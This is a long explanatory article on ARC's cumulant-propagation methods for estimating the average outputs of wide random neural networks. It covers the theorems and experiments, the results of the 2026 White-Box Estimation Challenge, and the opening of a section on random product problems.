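For the ReLU of a standard Gaussian, the first term of the series gives a variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.341. An algorithm that keeps only this term underestimates the variance by 27%, however wide the network is, and the error carries into the next layer. Keeping more terms reduces the error.

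The remedy is to expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For a Gaussian Z, the variance of φ(Z) then comes from the averages of φ(Z)² and φ(Z), which are one-dimensional integrals, so there is no series to cut off. Higher orders work similarly:

κ(φ(Z₁), φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂)) = Cov(φ(Z₁)², φ(Z₂)) − 2·E[φ(Z₁)]·Cov(φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂))

In each cumulant on the right, the neurons are all different, but they may be raised to powers. Wu and colleagues call these power cumulants. The algorithm computes them from the diagram summation formula, where the sum can now be cut off safely, and then converts them back to ordinary cumulants.

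This requires Hermite coefficients for φ², φ³ and so on. There are exact formulas for the ReLU. For the GELU and tanh, Wu and colleagues evaluate the integrals numerically using 100 fixed points, a step they concede is arguably not mechanistic.

Power cumulants do not handle the exception for odd K. With K = 3, for instance, cumulants such as κ(Z₁, Z₁, Z₂, Z₂) have squares of order 1/n², but the target is 1/n³. Keeping all the fourth cumulants would take too long, so the algorithm keeps a single number, their full trace (the sum of κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ) over all i and j).

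One number is enough because the weight matrix is random, which is easiest to see for K = 1. The variance of a pre-activation is a sum of the activations' variances, each multiplied by a squared weight, plus covariance terms with random signs. With many random weights, replacing every variance by the average variance changes the result very little. The squared difference is of order 1/n, which is the error allowed for K = 1.

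For K = 1 the whole algorithm is short:

1. Start with a mean of 0 for every input and an average variance of 1.
2. Multiply the means by the weight matrix. For each neuron, multiply the average variance by the sum of its squared incoming weights.
3. Treating each pre-activation as Gaussian, compute the mean and variance of each neuron's output.
4. Keep the means, average the variances into one number, and return to step 2. After the last weight matrix, the means are the estimate.

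Wu and colleagues call this method mean propagation, although Christiano and colleagues used that name for a method that keeps no variance. The version from Wu and colleagues takes about as much computation as two samples. Its error is of order 1/n, and sampling would need about n samples to match it.

Both repairs turned out to be necessary. When Wu and colleagues removed them in an experiment, the error no longer fell with width.

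### Augmented and factorized versions

The augmented version of the algorithm keeps further parts of the cumulants that take relatively little time to propagate. With K = 2, it adds the n sums Σᵢ κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ), one for each neuron j, and the full trace of the fourth cumulants. The error is still of order 1/nᴷ, but with a smaller constant. Augmentation raises the largest term in the FLOP count per layer from 7n³ to 11n³ for K = 2, and leaves the largest term unchanged for K = 3 and above.

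The factorized version matters more for the theory. For any K ≥ 3, it produces exactly the same estimates as the basic algorithm but is faster by a factor of about n. The basic algorithm with K = 3 stores a table of n³ third cumulants, and multiplying this table by the weight matrix takes time proportional to n⁴. But much of the table has a simple structure. For example, the term Cov(Z₁, Z₂)·Cov(Z₁, Z₃) in the three-neuron formula is built entirely from the much smaller table of covariances.

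The factorized version therefore stores three matrices A, B and C, each with n rows and J columns, from which any entry can be recovered:

κ(X_i, X_j, X_k) = Σ A(i, t) · B(j, t) · C(k, t), summed over t = 1, …, J

and averaged over the orderings of i, j and k. To pass through a weight matrix W, the algorithm replaces A, B and C by WA, WB and WC, which takes time proportional to n²J. It never writes out the full table. At width 1,000 the table would have a billion entries, whereas the three matrices have 18 million after the first hidden layer.

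However, every hidden layer adds 6n columns, so J is 6nℓ after ℓ layers and later layers take longer. The total time grows as L²n³ rather than Ln⁴, which makes the factorized version slower than the basic one in a deep enough network. Based on the two largest terms in each FLOP count, this happens at about 27 hidden layers for width 256 and K = 3.

For larger K, the algorithm splits the highest-order cumulants into products of two smaller tables. This works because the non-negligible diagrams that combine several cumulants at this order contain no closed loops, so cutting at a single neuron divides each diagram in two.

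### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues proved their results, Theorems 5.1 and 5.2, under the following conditions:

- The number of hidden layers stays fixed while the width n grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials.
- The weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n.
- The tolerance ε is at most 1 and shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- All methods multiply matrices in the ordinary way, without faster schemes such as Strassen's.

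Theorem 5.1 then guarantees an estimator with mean squared error O(ε²) for each output, averaged over the weights, and running time O(n²/ε²), which matches sampling up to a constant factor. If ε² is also O(1/n²), Theorem 5.2 reduces the running time to O(n/ε²), which is n times faster. The basic algorithm achieves the first bound, and the factorized version achieves the second.

In both cases the algorithm sets K to the smallest whole number for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². The table shows how running time grows with width at each order, leaving out constants and depth.

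| K | Mean squared error | Basic version | Factorized version | Sampling, for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | same as basic | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | same as basic | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

For a network of width 1,000 and K = 2, covariance propagation has a mean squared error of order one in a million and takes about 1,000³ = 10⁹ operations. Sampling needs a million runs to reach the same error, and each run takes about a million operations. The total is 10¹² operations, a thousand times as many.

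This comparison ignores sizeable constant factors. With four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues' implementation of K = 2 uses about as many FLOPs as 2,800 samples, so if the error were exactly one in a million, the advantage would be a factor of about 360 rather than 1,000. The factorized version of K = 3 also takes time proportional to n³, but at that depth it uses about 23 times as many FLOPs as K = 2.

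The basic version is n times faster than sampling in every row of the table, but the theorems guarantee less because they cover every permitted tolerance, including the least favourable ones. The advantage varies with the tolerance because K has to be a whole number. If ε² is slightly smaller than 1/n², K = 2 is no longer accurate enough, so the basic algorithm needs K = 3 and takes time n⁴. Sampling takes only slightly longer than n⁴ at that tolerance, so the two are about equally fast. The factorized version still takes n³, so it remains faster than sampling by a factor of n.

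This is also why Theorem 5.2 needs its extra condition. When ε² lies between 1/n and 1/n², the algorithm has to use K = 2, which has no faster factorized form, so it takes time n³ even when n/ε² is smaller.

The theorems cover only polynomial activation functions, so they exclude the ReLU, which Wu and colleagues used in most of their experiments. The diagram sum has finitely many terms for a polynomial but infinitely many for other functions, and Wu and colleagues do not expect the infinite sum to converge at any fixed width. They expect only that a sum cut off at a fixed point becomes more accurate as the width grows. The ReLU is also difficult because its higher Hermite coefficients can become arbitrarily large as the variance of a pre-activation approaches zero. Wu and colleagues believe that with more work the theorems will extend to nearly all activation functions in use, and they have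 reduced the problem to two conditions that such a function would have to satisfy.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on a bound on the true cumulants of a layer. If a product of these cumulants is connected through shared neurons, its sum over all the neurons involved grows no faster than n, however many cumulants the product contains.

For example, the sum of the squared covariances has n² terms but grows no faster than n, so a typical squared covariance is at most of order 1/n. The sum of the squared third cumulants has n³ terms and the same limit, so a typical squared third cumulant is at most of order 1/n². These bounds match the sizes given earlier, without assuming that activations are independent.

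Wu and colleagues prove this layer by layer. At the input, the only nonzero cumulants are the variances, which all equal 1, so the total is exactly n. An activation function replaces each cumulant with a combination of connected diagrams, so the product remains connected and the limit still holds.

Averaging over the weight matrix is the delicate step. The average of a product of independent Gaussian weights is a sum over all the ways of pairing them up, with a factor of 2/n for each pair. Pairing the weights can break a connected sum into separate pieces, each of which can contribute a factor of n. But each pair adds at most one piece, so its factor of 2/n cancels the extra factor of n up to a constant.

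The rest of the proof bounds the errors layer by layer. Suppose that every estimated cumulant at some layer is wrong by at most about n^(−K/2). The next layer gains new errors from the diagrams that the algorithm drops, which are no larger than this, and inherits old errors through the diagrams it keeps, where they are multiplied by true cumulants of bounded size. The number of diagrams does not depend on n, so the errors in the next layer are again at most about n^(−K/2), and the squared error at the output is of order 1/nᴷ. The theorems require a fixed depth because the constant in this bound can grow with every layer.

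The guarantee is an average over random networks, so it allows large errors on a few of them. The proof bounds every higher power of the error as well as the square, so the share of networks whose error exceeds the typical size by even a factor of n^0.1 shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. But this doesn't guarantee a small error on a network that someone has chosen or trained, which may well be one of the exceptions.

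### Deep networks, narrow networks and other weights

The theorems do not show how the error depends on depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture from a rough analysis that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of one sample, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where the constant depends only on K. The error of sampling does not depend on depth. The running time is at most a constant times L·nᴷ⁺¹ for the basic version of the algorithm and, for K of 3 or more, L²·nᴷ for the factorized version.

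If the conjectured bound describes the actual error, the advantage over sampling shrinks quickly as depth increases. Covariance propagation takes about as long as running n samples, which gives an error of 1/n. The error of covariance propagation would be about L²/n², which is smaller only if L is less than √n. Ignoring constants again, that limit is about 31 hidden layers at width 1,000. For the factorized version with K = 4, the same calculation gives a limit of n^(2/5), or about 16 layers. If depth grew in proportion to width, L/n would stay constant and the error would not fall as the network grew.

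ARC lists this last case, with depth growing linearly in the width, as an open problem. Wu and colleagues believe that some method without sampling can keep the error from growing with depth, but they have not found one. One of the researchers told a reader of *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the group has been studying how to estimate tensor network contractions, which are sums over products of tables that share indices, partly because the harder MLP cases appear to require them.

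Narrow networks are a separate open problem. The theorems exclude them by requiring that ε shrink no faster than a fixed power of 1/n. If the width stays fixed while the tolerance keeps shrinking, sampling eventually reaches any tolerance, since its error is 1/N after N samples. Cumulant propagation would have to keep raising K, with no guarantee that this helps. The diagram sum probably doesn't converge at a fixed width, so beyond some point higher orders may make the estimate worse.

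Wu and colleagues also leave open what happens when the weights are not Gaussian or not independent. The proof uses both properties when it averages over a weight matrix, because the rule for pairing up weights holds only for Gaussian variables, and independence gives each pair its simple factor of 2/n.

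## How the algorithm performs in practice

The theorems guarantee that cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide enough networks, but they don't specify how wide. Wu and colleagues therefore tested it on random ReLU networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They ran four versions of the algorithm (basic, augmented, factorized, and factorized augmented) with K from 1 to 4, and repeated each setting with five random draws of the weights. To estimate the true averages, they ran each network on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion. The mean squared error of these estimates is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ times the variance of a single output.

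### Counting the FLOPs

Nearly all the FLOPs in sampling come from matrix multiplication. Cumulant propagation also does a lot of entry-by-entry arithmetic at the activation functions. Wu and colleagues added this arithmetic to their count, since the standard counter in PyTorch, the software library they used, ignores it. It can matter a great deal. In the augmented version with K = 4 at width 256, the leading term of their formula for the FLOP count, which covers multiplication by the weights, makes up only about a tenth of the total.

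Another adjustment to the FLOP counts favours cumulant propagation. The covariance of neurons 1 and 2 is the same as that of neurons 2 and 1, and a full table of fourth cumulants contains most of its values 24 times. The code computes every copy, but Wu and colleagues leave out the redundant work on the grounds that an efficient implementation would avoid it. Their FLOP comparisons therefore describe a more efficient program than the one they ran. For fourth cumulants in the basic version, the count includes only 5/32 of the FLOPs that the code uses to multiply by the weights.

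### Accuracy at equal cost

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, sampling would need about 1,000 times as many FLOPs as the factorized versions to reach the same error. With 4 hidden layers, it would need roughly 10 to 100 times as many, and at most slightly more than 100 times. At this depth, the best versions have lower error than sampling does with the same compute, across seven orders of magnitude of compute. Mean propagation uses the least, about as much as two samples, and the most compute-intensive version uses as much as tens of millions of samples.

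With 8 hidden layers, the factorized versions perform worse than sampling once K reaches 4. Wu and colleagues expect them to outperform sampling again on wider networks, as the theory predicts.

However, quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly, is a stronger competitor than plain sampling, at between 1 and 10 times the efficiency on these networks. This hardly matters where the algorithm has a 1,000-fold advantage over plain sampling, but it could cancel much of a 10-fold advantage.

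The algorithm performs poorly on narrow networks, especially when they are also deep. Some errors exceed ten times the variance of a single output, so running the network on one random input would have given a better estimate. Raising K can increase the error on these networks, which fits the suspicion that the diagram sum does not converge at a fixed width.

### Scaling with width and depth

On networks with 4 hidden layers, the mean squared error closely follows the predicted 1/nᴷ once the width n is large. Doubling the width therefore halves the error for K = 1 and divides it by 16 for K = 4. This is good evidence that the predicted rate also holds for ReLU networks, although the theorems cover only polynomial activation functions.

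The dependence on depth L was only a conjecture, and the measurements roughly support it. At width 256 the error grows in proportion to Lᴷ when L is large. Combining this with the dependence on width and the running times gives a rule of thumb for the factorized version with K of 3 or 4: its advantage over sampling changes in proportion to

n² / Lᴷ⁺¹

Going from 2 to 4 hidden layers should then reduce the advantage 16-fold for K = 3 and 32-fold for K = 4, which is consistent with the measured drop from about 1,000 to between 10 and 100. Doubling the depth again, to 8 layers, reduces the advantage for K = 4 by another factor of 32, which is enough to turn it into a disadvantage. The network would have to be between five and six times as wide to offset that factor through width alone.

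When ARC later announced a contest on deeper networks, it acknowledged that its methods break down as depth grows. Two contestants' results fit this pattern. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) found that cumulant methods perform worse than sampling at width 256 with 32 layers. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reported a modified K = 3 method that outperforms sampling about 200-fold at width 1,024 with 16 layers.

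### Removing the two repairs

Without the two repairs described in the previous section, power cumulants and the extra full trace, the algorithm's error stops falling as width increases. Wu and colleagues found that this version was no longer competitive with sampling at width 256.

The case K = 1 tests the trace alone, because power cumulants make no difference there. Without the trace, the algorithm has no variance estimates and uses a variance of 1 for every pre-activation. In the first layer the true variance is about 2, so the average ReLU output is about 0.56, but the ablated version estimates 0.40. Widening the layer does not correct this error. The case K = 2 tests power cumulants alone, because the full trace is added only for odd K. Without power cumulants, the algorithm computes each neuron's variance from the first term of the covariance series, which gives the 27% underestimate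 described earlier.

### Other activation functions

Wu and colleagues repeated the main comparison at width 256 with the GELU and with tanh, an S-shaped function whose output stays between −1 and 1. The results were qualitatively similar to those for the ReLU.

The tanh networks needed a different set-up. Without biases, flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and every average is exactly zero. Wu and colleagues added random biases to avoid this. They also chose the spread of the weights and biases so that the variance of the pre-activations stays the same from layer to layer, and so that a small difference between two inputs neither grows nor shrinks on average. This makes the test harder, because the averages would be easy to guess if the signal faded with depth.

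### Running time

The method generally does considerably worse relative to sampling when measured in seconds rather than FLOPs. Wu and colleagues timed it on Nvidia B200 processors, again at width 256. It still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but ARC says it often loses.

Wu and colleagues say the algorithm runs slower than its FLOP count suggests because the program spends most of its time on a small share of the FLOPs, which it carries out inefficiently in pure Python. Redundant copies in the cumulant tables slow it further. Sampling, by contrast, consists almost entirely of large matrix multiplications, the operation for which the hardware and its software are best optimised. Wu and colleagues expect a more careful implementation to bring running time much closer to the FLOP count, especially for wide networks. That is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it, so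 the large gains it reports are in FLOPs and only partly in running time.

### Estimating rare events

The experiment most relevant to ARC's purposes is on low probability estimation. Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function, which returns 1 if its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output of such a neuron is the probability that its input exceeds 3. This probability varies greatly from neuron to neuron, so they sorted the cases into seven groups, each spanning a factor of ten in probability. For each group they calculated the relative error by dividing the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability, so an estimate of zero always has a relative error of 100%.

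The experiment used the factorized algorithm with K = 3, which took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With N = 5,695, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N, or about 1 in 5,700. At a probability 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. The relative error of sampling there is about 1,000%, since it is roughly 1/√(Np) for a small probability p. Cumulant propagation remained the best method tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, or about 1 in 57 million. Beyond that, no method did significantly better than guessing zero.

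The comparison included two methods that use samples more cleverly. Below 1/N, the ranking from best to worst was:

1. Cumulant propagation.
2. Sampling with cumulant extrapolation, which uses samples to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of each input to the threshold, and then applies the same Hermite formula as cumulant propagation.
3. Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation, which estimates only the mean and variance and takes the probability from the matching bell curve. It resembles a method that Wu and Hilton had tried on language models.
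4. Guessing zero.
5. Plain sampling.

The ranking helps separate two sources of the advantage. Part of it comes from extrapolation, since even samples can be used to estimate the probability of events that don't occur in them if the shape of the distribution is known. The rest comes from cumulant propagation computing the third cumulant more accurately than is possible with 5,695 samples. Replacing the sampled mean and variance in the Gaussian method with propagated ones made little difference, so most of that method's error comes from ignoring the higher cumulants.

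A small calculation shows why the third cumulant matters so much here. Scale a neuron's input to mean 0 and variance 1, and let κ₃ be its third cumulant. The first correction to the Gaussian probability of exceeding t is

κ₃ · (t² − 1) · f(t) / 6

where f(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. With κ₃ = 0.1, a slight asymmetry, the correction raises the probability of exceeding 3 by 44%, from 0.00135 to 0.00194. It triples the probability of exceeding 5, from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁷. The same growth eventually defeats the method, because the terms it drops also become more important further out. With κ₃ = −0.1, the corrected probability of exceeding 5 is negative.

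The result is impressive for the compute used, but these rare events are relatively easy for the algorithm to estimate. In a wide random network, the input to the threshold is nearly Gaussian, and the rare event is its upper tail, which the first few cumulants describe fairly well. They would be much less informative about an output that is ordinary on almost every input and extreme on a handful, which is closer to the failures that worry ARC.

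### Training a network on the estimates

The estimates are differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to each weight would change them. One can therefore train a network by adjusting its weights to lower the estimated loss, without running it on any inputs. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. They hope it will eventually produce safer models, because ordinary training may never sample an input that triggers a rare event with a very high loss, whereas a good estimate of the average loss would account for that event.

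They tried the idea on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. The teacher was a random ReLU network with hidden layers of width 16, and the student had hidden layers of width 8. Both had 4 hidden layers, 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs, which for a teacher output A and a student output B is

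E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

Every term on the right is a mean, a variance or a covariance. Wu and colleagues therefore combined the two networks into one with hidden layers of width 24, fed the same input to both halves with no connections between them, and ran covariance propagation on it. For comparison, they trained the student by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, using 36 random inputs per step so that each step used about as many FLOPs as a step of the covariance propagation method. Both methods took 256 steps, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each.

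Mechanistic distillation worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. Both methods reached losses low enough, compared with the average output variance of 0.23, to show that the student had learned more than the teacher's average outputs.

Wu and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the shortfall. First, the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as soon as training begins. Second, the mechanistic estimate has no noise but is biased, and a bias that pushes the weights in the same direction at every step accumulates. The loss estimated from 36 inputs is noisy but correct on average, so its errors tend to cancel over many steps.

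The small networks probably also put cumulant propagation at a disadvantage, since it works best on wide ones. Wu and colleagues kept them small because the learning problem can be difficult with a much wider teacher, and they used K = 2 because it is reasonably accurate even at width 8. The experiment shows that one can train on a mechanistic estimate, but it did not test the hoped-for safety benefit, because it contained no rare, harmful event.

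## An open contest on deeper random networks

Depth is the main weakness of ARC's methods. In May 2026, ARC invited outsiders to do better by launching the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The rules allowed white-box methods (which use a network's weights), black-box methods (which only observe its outputs), and mixtures of the two, but ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

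### The task and the score

Each entry was a program that took the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer over standard Gaussian inputs. AIcrowd compared these estimates with averages from a large sample of inputs. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant's survey of the published entries, compiled with a language model's help, reports that the sample had about a billion inputs per network.

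Each entry had a fixed budget of FLOPs per network. A special library counted them, so faster hardware gave no advantage. An entry that went over budget on a network got the score for guessing zero there. Otherwise its score on that network was

squared error × max(0.1, FLOPs used / FLOPs allowed)

and the final score was the average over all networks, with lower scores being better. The squared error here is the raw one, not divided by the variance of a single output.

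| Round | Width | Hidden layers | FLOPs per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network about 65,000 times. Plain sampling gains nothing from using less of it, since halving the number of samples halves the multiplier but doubles the error. A method that needs very little compute does gain from using less, but only down to a tenth of the budget.

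Most of the roughly $150,000 in prize money depends on a final run on fresh random networks. As of early December 2026, neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published the results, although one participant had expected an announcement on 15 November. For now the evidence is the public leaderboard, the organisers' remarks, and participants' accounts of their own entries.

The public leaderboard is only a rough guide, because an entry can overfit to the 50 networks used to score it. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used varying amounts of compute on the public networks but exactly the same amount on every hidden one. A final rescoring of the Phase 1 board removed the two leading entries, whose errors were far lower than any published method could explain.

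### Running the network on evenly spread inputs

Many of the strongest documented entries in Phase 1 used spherical cubature, which runs the network on a fixed, well-spread set of inputs. It relies on a simple property of ReLU networks without biases: doubling the input doubles the output. A random Gaussian input has a length and a direction, and the two are independent, so

E[M(X)] = E[length of X] × (average of M(u) over all directions u)

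where u has length 1. The average length has an exact formula, which gives 15.98 for an input of 256 numbers. Only the average over directions is still unknown.

Random directions cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. The most popular fixed set in Phase 1 avoids this with 66,048 directions: 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each. The cosine of the angle between any two directions from different groups is 1/16 or −1/16, so they are nearly perpendicular too. The average of any polynomial of degree 5 or less over this set equals its average over the whole sphere.

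Running the network 66,048 times in the ordinary way would slightly exceed the budget. Participants stayed within it by computing the first layer with a fast transform, skipping neurons that almost never fire, and multiplying matrices by Strassen's faster method.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for one such entry, against 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Monte Carlo sampling. The entry also stayed well under budget, so its score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ was 4.2 times better than that of sampling. It was not a leading entry: *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling*, a forum post about the same submission, gives its rank as 47th. Most of the higher-ranked participants published nothing about their methods.

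Choosing the directions better would gain little more. According to the census, the participant Kellen Heraty proved that no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions can improve on this one by more than 0.0233%. The bound applies to the average error over very wide random networks with 32 layers, and it holds even if the directions have unequal weights, as long as none is negative. Another participant estimated the gain from making the set exact for polynomials of higher degree. Exactness up to degree 5 reduces the error of random sampling about threefold, and exactness up to degree 32 would reduce it only about elevenfold, because a deep ReLU network has many kinks that polynomials approximate badly.

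Like quasi-Monte Carlo, cubature is not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it generalises from the directions tested, which don't depend on the weights.

### Blends of propagation and sampling

Propagation and sampling make errors for different reasons, so an average of their estimates can be better than either. Suppose their mean squared errors are A and B and the errors are unrelated. Putting weight w on propagation and 1 − w on sampling gives an error of

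w²A + (1 − w)²B

which is smallest when w = B/(A + B). If the error of sampling is three times that of propagation, the best weight for propagation is 0.75, and the blend has an error 25% below that of propagation alone.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry with exactly these weights, 0.75 for a version of covariance propagation and 0.25 for sampling. Its score was 24.85% below its baseline. The scoring rule also favoured this approach, because covariance propagation uses only about 2% of the Phase 2 budget and the multiplier stops falling at 10%. The entry could therefore add thousands of samples without penalty.

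Other blends use propagation to correct the result of running the network. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, describes a Phase 1 entry of this kind, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the 66,048 fixed directions, recording the average activations at layer 9 and at the last layer.
2. Estimate the layer-9 averages separately by carrying cumulants through the first nine layers.
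3. Take the difference between the two sets of layer-9 averages as a sign of how unrepresentative the chosen directions are for this network.
4. Predict the effect of that difference on the last layer with a fitted formula, and subtract part of it from the result.

The census reports that this correction lowered the squared error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of the 50 public networks. The entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, among the best of the documented Phase 1 entries.

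Replacing part of the sampling with a formula worked less well. The entry in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) runs evenly spread samples through 31 layers and computes the last layer analytically. In the census, an entry of this design scored 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, worse than good samplers achieved without the formula. Some participants used propagation only to sort neurons. They ran a quick pass to identify neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, which need little computation, and used the samples for the rest.

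### Why propagation fell behind at 32 layers

At 8 layers, in the warm-up round, the best entries appear to have been variants of ARC's factorized K = 3 algorithm, combined with trained networks that refined its estimates. At 32 layers, in Phase 1, the best methods instead tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

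Participants who tried both approaches scored much better with sampling. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for an entry without sampling, 18 times worse than the team's blend. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* reports 1.77 × 10⁻⁶ with propagation and 3.07 × 10⁻⁷ with sampling.

The basic reason is that sampling computes every layer exactly, whereas propagation makes a new approximation at each one. In the census, the participant hyojun_kwon finds that an error in the means passes from one layer to the next at about its original size, so the errors from 32 layers accumulate.

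The approximations probably also get worse with depth. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), from a public discussion in July, notes that the variance of the activations in deeper layers is concentrated in fewer directions. Each pre-activation is then a sum of fewer independent contributions, so there is less reason to expect it to be close to Gaussian.

Correcting the errors is hard because errors from different steps partly cancel. When the participant trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances in a tuned propagation method with the true ones, the final answer became 8.5 times worse.

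The compute budget was also hard to use well with propagation. At width 256, covariance propagation takes less than 1% of the compute the contest allowed. The participant jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with sampling at that level of compute and found them about equally accurate on networks of the Phase 1 shape. Sampling matched the analytic method at a depth of less than 24 layers for width 64, about 32 for width 256, and at least 48 for width 1,024. But sampling can use the rest of the budget to draw more samples, while propagation would have to use it to compute higher cumulants, which help much less in deep networks. In hyojun_kwon's tests, the gain from ARC's K = 3 algorithm fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the algorithm was also unstable. With K = 4, it ran out of memory.

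This pattern fits the previous section's rule of thumb that the factorized algorithm's advantage is proportional to n²/Lᴷ⁺¹. With K = 3, the advantage should fall by a factor of 256 from the warm-up networks to the Phase 1 networks, then return to exactly the warm-up level for the Phase 2 networks.

### Propagation on the wider networks of Phase 2

The organisers chose the Phase 2 shape to make cumulant propagation more competitive, and it became so. 504aldo's modified K = 3 method, whose 200-fold advantage was mentioned earlier, scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, while pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

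ARC's factorized K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size, so 504aldo first rearranged it to use fewer matrix products. Computing the fourth cumulants in full would also have taken too much compute, but 504aldo found that the part of them that matters is close to a multiple of the covariance matrix, except on the diagonal. Approximating that part with one number per layer cut the squared error from 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. The reason for this relationship is unknown, and 504aldo fitted the numbers on eight of the public networks.

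Most of the later improvements reduced the FLOP count. Third cumulants account for 95% of the method's FLOPs, because each layer creates new ones that the method must carry through all the layers after it. After a few layers, each layer's contribution lies mostly in a limited set of directions. The method therefore compresses contributions more than four layers old from 1,024 dimensions to 384, and compresses them further after seven layers. Dropping them and keeping only those from the newest four layers makes the error about 50 times larger.

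The language model Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. ARC had encouraged using language models, partly to find out how much they can contribute when a research problem has a clear numerical score.

In September the entry ranked 10th of 139. The leader then had a score about half as large and had not published a method. After 504aldo released the code, other participants submitted copies of it. One who had made it slightly more efficient reported scoring 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ and ranking only about 80th, so around 80 entries were more than 200 times better than pure sampling. No documented method based on running the network comes close to that, so propagation very probably led in Phase 2, although the leaders' methods remain unknown.

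### ARC's expectation after Phase 1

ARC's expectation was about the best possible algorithms, so it could still be right even though the best known ones in Phase 1 used sampling. But Phase 1 also casts some doubt on the matching sampling principle, which says only that mechanistic estimators can match plain random sampling. According to the census, the best score for propagation without sampling was about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷, worse than the 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ of plain sampling. This does not refute the principle, since a better estimator may exist, but nobody has documented one for networks of this shape, even with a contest and prize money.

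At the July discussion, the organisers said cumulant propagation will probably beat quasi-Monte Carlo in the long run. They planned to build a strong quasi-Monte Carlo baseline to test this. For deep networks, their most promising idea was to use more compute to track the directions in which activations vary most.

They also consider sampling methods less interesting as research. For the prizes that don't depend on score alone, ARC prefers mechanistic ideas to heavy sampling and finely tuned constants (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, 2026). This fits ARC's aims, since even a well-spread set of 66,048 inputs would probably miss a one-in-a-million failure.

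One experiment in the census gives some support to the organisers' optimism. When trim_qe was given the true means and covariances, and each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants, its estimate scored 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, beating the best score left on the Phase 1 board after the rescoring, 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. A modest set of summary numbers therefore contains enough information to win, even at 32 layers. But the true values came from very large samples, and nobody has shown how to compute them from the weights within the budget.

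The success of propagation in Phase 2 is weak evidence that this is possible, because the ratio of depth to width was only 1/64, compared with 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/32 in the warm-up. A sampling-free method that beat good cubature at the Phase 1 ratio would be convincing evidence, but no documented entry has done that.

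## Random half-spaces, 3-SAT formulas and permanents

Alongside its work on networks, ARC looked for mechanistic estimates in simpler problems, where the output is a product of many random factors. The methods appear in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, a post of May 2026 that links to four sets of internal notes. Every problem in it has the form

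M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_m, x)

where x is the random input, F is a simple function, and c₁ to c_m are random parameters that stay fixed while x varies. The estimator receives the parameters and must estimate the average of M over x. As with random networks, its squared error is averaged over random draws of the parameters.

In the three main problems, F returns only 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only when every factor is 1. The average is therefore the probability that x passes all m tests. An estimate that presumes independence multiplies the probabilities of passing each test. But all the tests apply to the same x, and for any particular set of parameters they are not independent.

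### The three problems

A half-space is the set of points x on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, where the dot product c·x is at least zero. Both c and x are lists of n standard Gaussian numbers. Only the direction of x matters, so the average over x is the share of a sphere's surface that lies inside all m half-spaces. It is also the probability that all m neurons of a one-layer ReLU network are active when the rows of its weight matrix are c₁ to c_m. One half-space covers half the sphere, and the intersection of m random ones covers 2⁻ᵐ of it on average.

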